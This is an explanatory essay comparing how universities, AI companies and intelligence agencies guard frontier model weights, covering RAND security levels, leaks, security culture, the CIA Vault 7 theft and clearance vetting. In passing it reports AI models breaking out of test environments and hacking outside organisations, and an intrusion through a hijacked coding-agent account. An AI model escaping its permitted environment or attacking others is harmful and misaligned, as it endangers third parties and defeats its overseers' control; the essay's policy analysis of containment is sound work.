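# How universities, companies and government agencies compare at containing highly capable AI models

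## What has to be contained, and who might hold it

Containing an AI model means keeping its weights, its dangerous uses and its own actions within limits set by the organisation that holds it. That organisation, the host institution, runs the computers that train the model or serve its users. It could be a university laboratory, a commercial AI company, or an intelligence or defence agency. Companies hold nearly all of the most capable models, mostly because they could pay for them, and nobody chose them for their ability to contain the models. Whether another host would do better depends a good deal on which kind of failure one is worried about.

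### Frontier models and their weights

RAND, an American research organisation that has long worked on national security, defined a frontier model in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. The large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples.

Such a model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with billions of other numbers called weights, and predicts the next fragment of text. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over a vast quantity of text until the predictions become good. Whatever the model has learned about chemistry, or about finding flaws in software, is stored in the weights, in a file that runs to terabytes for frontier models. The architecture, which specifies how the numbers are combined, takes up a tiny amount of space by comparison.

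Making the weights is the expensive part. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent for roughly 750 words.

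The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A company can refuse a customer's request, log it or close the account only while the model runs on machines the company controls. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, added that whoever has the weights can remove the safety training. Nobody can recall a copy of the weights, so a developer that publishes them has no further reason to guard its own copies, and the question of containment applies only to closed models.

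### Three kinds of failure

**Theft or leak.** The most obvious failure is that the weights, or the methods for making them, get out, whether through theft or by mistake. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on company security, lists a hacker who reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology, and two mistakes at Anthropic in March 2026. A badly configured website system revealed an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code.

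*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen weights give their new owner a working model at once, while stolen methods, which it calls "algorithmic insights", help the owner build every later model. Better algorithms alone have been halving the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. But training methods are of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply them. A criminal gang would presumably want the weights, while a state with its own AI industry might get more from the methods.

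Methods are also harder to contain. A host can keep a file of several terabytes on a few servers and monitor for outgoing transfers of that size, but someone might learn the idea behind a major advance by overhearing a phone call. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about leaks through people, including at conference talks and parties, which network security can't prevent.

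A model's capabilities can also be extracted without a break-in, through distillation. A developer asks somebody else's model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA say that China-based AI companies are doing this to American frontier models. Distillation is a risk for any host that sells access to the public, however well it guards its servers, but mostly not for an agency that keeps a model for its own staff.

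**Misuse by trusted people** can happen without the weights ever moving. An employee or contractor can use a model for something its host forbids, or give others access to it. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor, on the day the company opened the model to a small circle of approved users. Insiders can also do damage without using the model. Thiergart warned that training data, or the model itself, could be covertly sabotaged, and that this might show up only as slightly disappointing performance.

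Opportunities to misuse a model are greatest inside the company that developed it, because some people there are cleared to use versions with no safeguards to get around. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, for testing. They also keep versions that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

Theft and misuse overlap, since insiders steal too. Thiergart gives the example of an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design from Google. The distinction is still useful, because limiting what insiders can take doesn't stop them from misusing the model at their desks.

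**The model acts outside its permitted environment.** This failure endangers other people's computers, not just the host's. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and shares AI models. Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that three of its own models had hacked outside organisations (Young, 2026, *Anthropic finds three hacks by its AI models after OpenAI disclosure*). A model that copied its own weights to an outside server would combine this failure with theft.

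Thiergart advises treating a capable model as a new type of insider that may work with more autonomy than any employee and attack in ways that security staff have never seen. Thiergart does not believe that any design could hold a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, indefinitely, but strong containment would allow time to find something better.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

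Most people in the field now use the scale from RAND's 2024 report. It ranks attacking operations by people, time and money, from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity), and defences from SL1 to SL5 (SL stands for security level). Each security level should stop attackers of the same number. The resources in this table are RAND's, and the examples are illustrations.

| Level | Resources behind the attack | What the level should stop |
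|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | A hobbyist tries one well-known software flaw on thousands of organisations |
| SL2 | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A professional hacker sends staff fake login pages to collect their passwords |
| SL3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | A disgruntled researcher tries to copy the weights before resigning |
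| SL4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | A foreign intelligence service pairs hackers with a recruited employee, as one of its many operations that year |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A major power makes one company's weights a national priority and uses secret software flaws, tampered hardware and spies together |

The levels are cumulative. For comparing hosts, the biggest step is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders at all. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, but that one could only "plausibly" claim the same for SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, which requires a completely isolated network among other things, and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community.

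RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but the upper levels are less certain because the experts disagreed about what would stop a determined state. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5-class operation.

The scale also measures only part of containment. RAND built it to address the theft of weights and explicitly excluded the misuse of legitimate access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel scale for methods. Neither scale covers whether a host's own model will break into someone else's network, so a company could reach SL4 and still have an incident like OpenAI's in July.

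Estimates since 2025 have put the leading companies at SL3 or a little below it. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on reaching SL5, guessed that most were finishing SL2 and starting on SL3, with some much lower. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026 and noted that Anthropic had adopted a few SL4 measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run.

The newest ratings come from security reviews that the *Financial Times* described in early December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that they put both below it. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems.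 That is a fair complaint about precision, but in its August risk report Anthropic had called the security for its more capable models not good enough, and had put sophisticated insiders and state attackers with chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope". It added that no frontier developer does better. A rating just below SL3 looks about right, since that level is supposed to cover insiders.

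An organization that stays at SL3 may be less protected each year, because RAND ranks its security levels by the attackers' numbers and budget, and AI lets attackers do the same work with fewer people and less money. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of a competitor's model. Breaking into a company is not the same as copying its model weights, but Hacktron did it with three people, and SL3 is meant to keep out ten experienced professionals.

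### What each host holds today

Companies train the strongest models and earn their money by letting customers use them over the internet, which limits how far they can isolate the weights. They also hold the unreleased models and the versions without safeguards, which are probably the most dangerous models in existence. The head of Strider, a firm that tracks state-backed espionage, says that spies now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). OpenAI and Anthropic have been hiring from the American intelligence services in response to the threat.

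Intelligence and defence agencies mostly use models that companies built. Claude was the first commercial language model authorised for classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, and the NSA was using Claude Mythos even while the administration tried to cut Anthropic out of federal contracts. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses and now seek defence partnerships.

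An agency that queries a model on a company's servers has no weights to lose, though its staff can still misuse the model. An agency that runs the model on its own machines is a full host, but its security protects only its own copy. The company that trained the model keeps another copy at about SL3, and a sensible thief would target that one because it is less secure.

Universities cannot afford to train the most capable models. Academic laboratories hold smaller models, specialised ones for subjects such as biology, and copies of models whose developers have already published the weights. Theft of those copies hardly matters, but even a small specialised model can be dangerous in its field. Methods for improving models can also be dangerous. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a small team, or even one person, can often afford to make a public model considerably more capable by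 using techniques applied after the main training. A university laboratory can discover such a technique on an ordinary grant, and researchers there will be inclined to publish it.

Contractor-operated national laboratories combine features of these hosts. The government owns the site, and a university, a company or a consortium runs it under contract. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design American nuclear weapons, are the best known. Their scientists work for the contractor but are bound by the government's secrecy rules.

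### Why counting leaks does not rank the hosts

The host with the fewest known leaks is not necessarily the safest. The number of published leaks is the product of four quantities: the number of attempts, the share that succeed, the share of successes that the host notices, and the share of those that it makes public. Only the success rate measures how good the defences are, and outsiders hardly ever see it.

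The number of breaches an institution publishes can be a misleading measure of its security, as some invented figures show. Suppose attackers try a company 200 times in a year and get in 4 times. The company notices 3 of these breaches and publishes 2. Attackers also try an agency 200 times and get in 10 times, of which the agency notices 5 and publishes 1. They try a university only 20 times and get in 4 times, and the university notices and publishes 1. The company has published the most breaches even though it has the best defences, with 2% of attacks succeeding, compared with 5% at the agency and 20% at the university.

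The gaps in the public record are probably large. RAND reported that most intrusions by advanced attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop such attacks. An agency can also often classify the news of its own breach, which a university cannot do. Model breakouts can go unreported too. In the summer of 2026, a count of public reports made before OpenAI's disclosure would have missed all three of Anthropic's cases.

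A leaked staff memo and a leaked frontier model also each add one to such a count, even though they are different kinds of leak. It is sometimes unclear which institution a leak should be attributed to. Meta's LLaMA model got onto the open internet in March 2023, after Meta had shared the weights with approved outside researchers. That leak could be attributed to Meta or to whichever institution let a copy out.

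## Security culture: what each kind of host rewards

An organisation's security culture is what its people do about security when nobody is checking. It is shaped by written rules, but also by what earns promotion, funding or colleagues' respect. When security slows down the work that people are rewarded for, they look for workarounds. These eventually become normal practice, and newcomers learn them in their first weeks. A workaround may do no harm for years, until a thief, a disgruntled colleague or an AI model exploits it.

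### Universities reward publication

Academic scientists win jobs and grants by publishing, and colleagues trust their results more when others can reproduce them. In machine learning, that takes the code, the training data and often the weights. Researchers who withhold a model lose citations and goodwill, and they get no credit from the people their caution protects. A laboratory that expects to publish a model within the year also has little reason to secure it before then, so copies tend to accumulate wherever students and visitors find it convenient to keep them.

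American policy has backed this habit for four decades. The Reagan administration set the rule in NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (September 1985). The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of this research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. Nobody may restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

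The administration knew that the Soviet bloc was collecting technology on American campuses. But a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson of Cornell University had concluded that universities and open publication were only a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union. Six days after the directive's date, the White House (1985) said it was responding to widespread concern that controls could restrain the free exchange of scientific information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that academics were relieved, but it also pointed to a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum.

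Corson's finding applies poorly to AI models. A foreign engineer who read an American paper on alloys in 1982 still had years of work to do before a factory could use it, whereas a downloaded model is already finished. The directive also offers only two categories, classified or open, and a dangerous university model that contains no government secrets fits neither well.

Export law gives a university laboratory with many foreign students a legal reason to promise publication, on top of the academic ones. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), explains that NSDD-189 is still current and that the rules on dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications, follow the same idea. Under those rules, giving a foreign national technical details can count as an export even inside an American laboratory.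 Fundamental research is exempt as long as the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. If a university agrees to keep a model's details confidential, it may lose the exemption and may then need a licence before a Chinese doctoral student can work on the project.

The US government has been narrowing this openness since 2021, mostly out of concern about China. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to investigate their ties with China, Russia and Iran by the end of the month or risk losing federal money, according to *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). It told them to assess how far they had exposed sensitive research and to end problematic partnerships. A White House strategy from the same month would cut high-risk entities off from fundamental research funding and automate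 the vetting of proposals, ExecutiveGov reported. Nearly all of these measures concern whom a university works with. The strategy's cybersecurity guidelines for researchers come closest to addressing how a laboratory guards a model on its own servers, but guidelines do little to offset the career rewards for publishing.

### What sharing by trust allowed at Meta

Meta is a company, but in February 2023 it shared its LLaMA language models much as laboratories share materials with each other. Anyone could read the code, but researchers had to fill in a form to request the weights. Meta approved applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories, and the licence allowed only non-commercial research. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which users download from each other's computers,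 so Meta had no central server to shut down.

Meta checked applicants before approving them. Once approved, researchers downloaded the complete files, and after that Meta had no control and relied on a promise. In effect, every recipient became another host, with whatever security their laboratory had.

Trust of this kind gets weaker as the number of recipients grows, even if nearly all of them are honest. Suppose 1,000 people receive the weights and each has a 99.9% chance of keeping them safe, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 keep them safe is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one leak.

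The leak seems to have done Meta little harm. A few months later the company let the public download the successor, Llama 2, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to the original. But later in March 2023 a Stanford group trained the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions for under $600 and published its method, so anyone with the leaked weights could do the same. The same access arrangement would have failed in the same way with a more dangerous model.

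### Leaving dangerous data out of biological models

Some academic builders of biological models have kept publishing them by leaving the most hazardous data out of training, in the hope that the resulting model is safe for anyone to have. Evo 2 is the best-known example. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, built it with Stanford University, the chipmaker Nvidia and others, and released it in February 2025. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the living world, and it can predict the effects of mutations and write new sequences. The builders excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. They then published the weights, code and training data.

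Limiting what the model itself can do suits a university well because people don't have to change their daily habits. Nobody has to guard a server or vet a visiting student, and anyone who steals the model gets the same limited version that everyone else uses.

The weakness is that someone else can put the data back. Virus genomes are available in public databases, and further training costs far less than building the model did. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. It could also just barely pick out variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The training restored only part of a modest ability, which is far short of designing a pathogen.

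A second result from 2025 is a reason for some caution. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute gave Evo models extra training on one family of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria, and used the models to design complete genomes for them. Sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The researchers kept human viruses out of the project, but the result shows that a little extra training on a narrow family of viruses can take such a model from prediction to designing working genomes. A human virus would presumably be much harder, because bacteriophages are small and easy to test.

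Excluding dangerous material from training data is better than nothing, particularly for hosts that would otherwise publish everything without safeguards. It is less promising for general-purpose models. Virus genomes are easy to identify and remove, but a model learns to write software and to break into computers largely from the same code and documentation.

### Companies reward speed

Companies have a commercial reason to keep their best models secret, and some have moved away from academic habits. Google DeepMind told American lawmakers in 2023 that it was rethinking how it published its work because of China, according to The Washington Times (2024). A source close to the lawmakers' visit thought the company was more attentive to research security than academics were. That is one person's impression, but it fits the incentives, since professors earn citations by publishing the kind of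 methods that a company loses money by revealing to rivals.

Companies also lose money when a rival releases a better model first, and they notice that loss sooner. OpenAI is the best-documented case. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff had begun raising security concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to senior leaders and the board (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026, carried by AsiaOne). Some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders facing such competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

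The way OpenAI stored its code shows how that priority can create a security risk. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, or "monorepo", which makes it easier for programmers to work across projects. This also let anyone with access to the code see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, two widely used services for sharing code and messages. The repository's size and complexity may have put off some attackers for a time, but AI agents can now sift through that much material, which has made OpenAI's years-old practice more dangerous.

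In 2026, the small security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI and reached this same repository in less than 72 hours, as *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) recounts. The researchers started from a bug in OpenAI's public forum and combined two serious flaws to take over employees' ChatGPT accounts. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, then gave them access to the monorepo. They submitted one harmless proposed change and stopped without reading the source code. Employees connect such agents to their code, messages and email to make the agents more useful, and an intruder who takes over the account gains the same access.

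OpenAI disputes some of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said it invests heavily in security. Storing the weights separately would help protect them, but the staff complaints were largely about methods.

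Pressure to move quickly also affected how OpenAI supervised its models. The New York Times saw emails in which two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026, carried by Business Standard). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the two employees wanted would have stopped the attacks, but the exchange is unusually direct evidence of how OpenAI handled a conflict between a deadline and a precaution.

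In August 2026, the month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI senior executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own account, which described a temporary "sprint" involving a quarter of its *product* engineers. OpenAI has promised another sprint with outside researchers and plans to more than quadruple what it pays people who report critical flaws. Moving that many engineers takes them away from their usual work, so it is better evidence of changed priorities than a statement would be. It doesn't yet show that an engineer who delays a release over a security problem will do as well at OpenAI as one who ships on time.

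Other AI companies had habits similar to OpenAI's. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, interviewed insiders at several leading companies and heard of researchers working from Starbucks and running experiments on laptops without proper supervision, The Washington Times reported. One security official reportedly wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the company's own. Gladstone's founders pointed out that a thief would have no reason to reveal what it had stolen.

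People at these companies often defend putting speed first by saying that security would let China catch up. Edouard Harris of Gladstone called that an illusion, because Chinese spies were already routinely stealing American work. Either side could be right, depending on how likely theft is. Suppose a company is six months ahead and strong security would shorten that lead by one month. If a rival has a 50% chance of stealing everything without strong security and a 20% chance with it, the expected lead is three months for the fast company and four for the careful one. If the chance of theft without strong security is only 30%, the fast company's expected lead is 4.2 months, slightly more than the careful company's four. Executives will tend to underestimate the chance of theft, because they see the effects of delay at every release but may never find out about a theft.

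### The CIA unit that rewarded building tools

Intelligence agencies depend on secrecy, yet the CIA lost a collection of its own hacking tools. In March 2017 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the collection, which it called "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described this as the largest data loss in the agency's history and concluded that an employee had stolen the material in spring 2016. The tools came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which built them, and from a software development network called DevLAN. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published descriptions of 35 tools. A court later sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA officer, to 40 years in prison for the theft and other crimes, according to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*.

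The task force put the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is so wide because DevLAN did not record what its users did. For the same reason, the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if the thief had quietly given the files to a foreign state.

The review found several gaps at once, and each made the others worse.

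| What the review found | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| No monitoring of users and no robust server logs | Copying goes unnoticed, and investigators cannot measure it later |
| Most of the sensitive tools sat outside separate compartments | One person's access reaches far beyond that person's own work |
| Users shared administrator passwords | A log cannot show which person used them |
| No effective controls on removable media | A user can copy files to a portable drive |
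| Old data stayed available indefinitely | One theft can take in years of work |

The task force blamed a culture that had developed over years and "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". The reasons were similar to those at the companies. The unit's job was to supply hacking tools, and demand for them was growing. It had not planned how to limit the damage if the tools got out, because planning would have taken time from building more of them. Like other operational units, it ran its own computer systems outside the control of the agency's main IT department, for the sake of "mission functionality and speed". These units could largely decide whether and how strictly to police their systems.

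No single officer had the power to make sure that every CIA system was secure, so no one was accountable for DevLAN. The agency's security training and reviews for people with special computer privileges focused on the main office network and left out the developers of the hacking tools. Nobody was monitoring DevLAN, so its users had no reports of security failures to learn from.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the most valuable files on DevLAN, a "Gold" folder with the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected, and at several terabytes it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also published older material when the folder contained newer versions that were easier to exploit. This is encouraging for anyone guarding model weights, which can be about as large, but size alone would be a poor defence because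 the upper estimate of what the thief took is well above several terabytes.

### Does an agency's secrecy make for better security?

The usual argument for giving dangerous models to an agency is that its people take secrecy seriously, and they clearly do when it comes to talking and publishing. A professor who describes a new training method at a conference is doing the job well. A company researcher who does so without permission may be fired, and an intelligence officer who reveals classified work may go to prison. This is a real advantage for an agency, because the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about methods leaking through people. But the advantage is mainly limited to what people say and publish, and the CIA's Vault 7 leak was a failure of ordinary computer security.

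The CIA's rules were part of the problem. They were strict about secrets but undemanding for networks like DevLAN. At the time of the theft, DevLAN was officially accredited and complied with every agency requirement, even though daily practice on it was, in the words of the CIA review, "woefully lax".

Congress had exempted intelligence agencies from the baseline cybersecurity requirements for federal bodies because it assumed they would do more than the rest of the government. Senator Ron Wyden obtained part of the CIA review after prosecutors had used it in court. He called the exemption a mistake in a letter to the director of national intelligence, which his office described in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*.

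On the available evidence, the CIA unit's daily practice looks much like OpenAI's. Both made work easy to find for people who didn't need it, and both say they guarded their most valuable files more closely. The justification is similar too. EconoTimes notes that the companies' relatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work. OpenAI has less excuse, because it could have read about the CIA's experience.

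The comparison has limits. The CIA theft is ten years old, and the agency may well have since followed its task force's advice to separate tools and people and enforce need-to-know, the rule that even a cleared person sees only what their own task requires. The evidence also differs in kind, because the CIA examined itself candidly in a document it never meant to publish, while the OpenAI accounts come largely from unnamed current and former employees. And one unit is not a fair sample of an agency. Still, a 1999 presidential review had already criticised security at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so Vault 7 was not the first lapse of its kind in a secret institution.

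The CIA's main office network was much better protected than DevLAN, and the task force called the agency an early leader in securing it. But a frontier model would probably run elsewhere, because a unit that wanted one for hacking or analysis would want it next to its own tools and data. The agency counts any computer system that an operational unit manages as a "mission system". Unless the agency had changed how it governs such systems, the weights would end up in the part of the CIA that had valued speed most.

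## Clearances and vetting: what screening people can and cannot do

Joshua Schulte held a Top Secret clearance when he stole the CIA's hacking tools. A security clearance is a government's formal decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. The investigation is much more intrusive than any check a company or university makes before hiring, and it is a large part of why an intelligence agency seems a safer place to keep a dangerous model. It is reasonably good at finding past trouble, such as debts and arrests, but predicting who will betray an employer years later is much harder.

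### How an American gets a clearance

DCSA's *FAQs* explain that people can't apply for a clearance on their own and need an employer to sponsor them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the federal government's background checks. A private contractor can sponsor only someone who needs classified information to work on a classified contract, and the government decides whether to grant the clearance. A commercial model's weights are a trade secret, not a government secret, so an AI company can't have its engineers cleared just because they handle the weights.

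The candidate fills in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and gives fingerprints. The employment section covers the past ten years without gaps, and candidates have to list even verbal warnings. According to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*, investigators may then search the records of police, courts, employers, schools and creditors, and interview the candidate as well as friends, co-workers, landlords, relatives and neighbours. Candidates who lie on the form can lose the job or be prosecuted.

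Some people get access to classified information before their background investigation is finished. For an interim Secret clearance, the government requires a clean questionnaire, clean fingerprint and local record checks, and proof of citizenship, and the rest of the investigation can come later.

When the investigators have finished, an official called an adjudicator compares their report with 13 guidelines. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which apply across the government, cover subjects including allegiance, foreign influence, money, drugs, alcohol, crime, psychological conditions and the handling of protected information. The adjudicator weighs the "whole person" rather than adding up points, and considers how long ago something happened, how old the candidate was and whether anyone could use it for blackmail. Any doubt counts against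 the candidate. The main difficulty, according to the guidelines, is that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so an adjudicator can only look for signs of its absence.

A contractor's employee who is refused a clearance can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, cross-examine witnesses and then appeal. Successful candidates receive a clearance at one of three levels (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and need separate approval for some especially sensitive programmes. Even with these approvals, they may see only the information they need to know for their work.

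### Months of waiting, then automated checks

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported the latest average waits for contractors' employees in 2026:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The decision takes longer than the investigation at both levels. These averages include every case, whereas the government used to publish figures for only the fastest 90%, so the difference between the two doesn't show how much the process has slowed. The older figures were also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, analysed data on waiting times from seven agencies for *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) and found 86% of the figures inaccurate. Much of what the government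 told Congress and the public about 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

Investigations for the most sensitive posts averaged 82 days in the quarter to June 2026, down from 108 in the previous quarter but still above the goal of 45. These figures come from the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) by the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform. But the number of open cases at DCSA grew from about 101,000 to 121,000 in the same quarter.

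The delays affect agencies that need technical staff quickly. The cyber-defence agency CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). DCSA hopes AI will help. An official describes having AI make "these little tiny decisions" before a human sees the case (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). A capable model that sorts background files would itself have access to a lot of information that spies want.

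The government used to reinvestigate many clearance holders only every five years. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, and now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking records for new problems. About 984,000 contractors' employees are enrolled. Continuous vetting is clearly better at catching anything that leaves a record, such as an arrest, but it won't reveal changes that don't, such as a researcher coming to hate their manager.

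Someone also has to follow up the alerts. ClearanceJobs reported that contractors have no reliable timetable for this and that some people with unresolved alerts still work in trusted positions. The Performance Accountability Council rated the government's progress on managing personnel risk "Poor", mainly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

### What the known spies had in common

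The Pentagon set up a research centre on trustworthy personnel in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radio operator who had spied for the Soviet Union for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the centre, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, 67 of whom began after the Cold War, in 1990 or later.

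Sixty percent of the 67 volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy. Family or friends recruited 40% of the others. Money was a motive for 28% of the full group, compared with more than 40% in earlier decades, and 68% received no payment. Divided loyalties were the next most common motive, at 22%, followed by disgruntlement and a wish to please someone.

These findings suggest that spies are hard to catch at the point of hiring. A credit report can reveal debts, but a grudge may begin years after the person starts work. Someone who volunteers to spy may have had no earlier contact with a foreign government for an investigator to find. Herbig also examined the personal crises that preceded some of the offences, and a divorce or a missed promotion can happen after a person has passed screening.

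The study covers only people whom the authorities caught, not the candidates whom vetting turned away or those who never applied because they knew what investigators would find. It therefore doesn't show that clearances don't work. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, noted that slightly more than 4 million people held clearances in 2016. Sixty-seven known offenders in about 25 years, some of whom had no clearance, is a tiny number by comparison. Vetting may be part of the reason, or betrayal may be rare among people of this kind anyway. Nobody has run an experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

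Some failures happened simply because investigators hadn't done the work. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) pointed to repeated cases of incomplete or fraudulent checks. Federal prosecutors accused USIS, then the largest private firm doing background investigations, of submitting at least 665,000 files without a proper review. USIS had vetted Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA files in 2013, and Aaron Alexis, a contractor who killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard that year.

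### The arithmetic of a rare crime

Even careful investigators can flag far more loyal people than disloyal ones, because so few people are disloyal. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 5 of whom would betray it. A screen that catches 80% of the betrayers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would be impressive for any method of judging character, but it would flag about 250 loyal staff along with 4 betrayers.

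The screen catches 4 of the 5 betrayers. It also flags 5% of the 4,995 loyal employees, or about 250 people, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the roughly 254 suspects are betrayers. The fifth betrayer passes and may now get more access than before.

If the company checked the 254 suspects again with an equally accurate screen whose mistakes were independent of the first's, it would clear most of the innocent people and leave about 16 suspects, roughly 3 of them real betrayers. But the second screen would also clear another betrayer, on average, so the company would miss about 2 of the 5. The company could instead screen only the people who can do the most harm. If 200 employees can copy the weights, the same screen would wrongly flag about 10 of them, few enough for a small security team to investigate properly.

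The polygraph, or lie detector, is the best-studied example of this problem. An examiner asks questions while the machine records physical signs such as heart rate, then infers from those signs whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence at the government's request and worked through an example with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using a test assumed to be more accurate than the research would justify.

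| How examiners set the test | People who fail | Spies among them | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 1,606 | 8 | 2 |
| To spare loyal employees | 41 | 2 | 8 |

Polygraphs are probably less accurate in real security screening than in the 57 studies the council relied on. Those studies all concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime, so the people being tested knew exactly what they were lying about. Security screening uses vague questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and honest people may be unsure what counts. People can also learn to manipulate their physical responses, and a foreign intelligence service has good reason to teach them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow.

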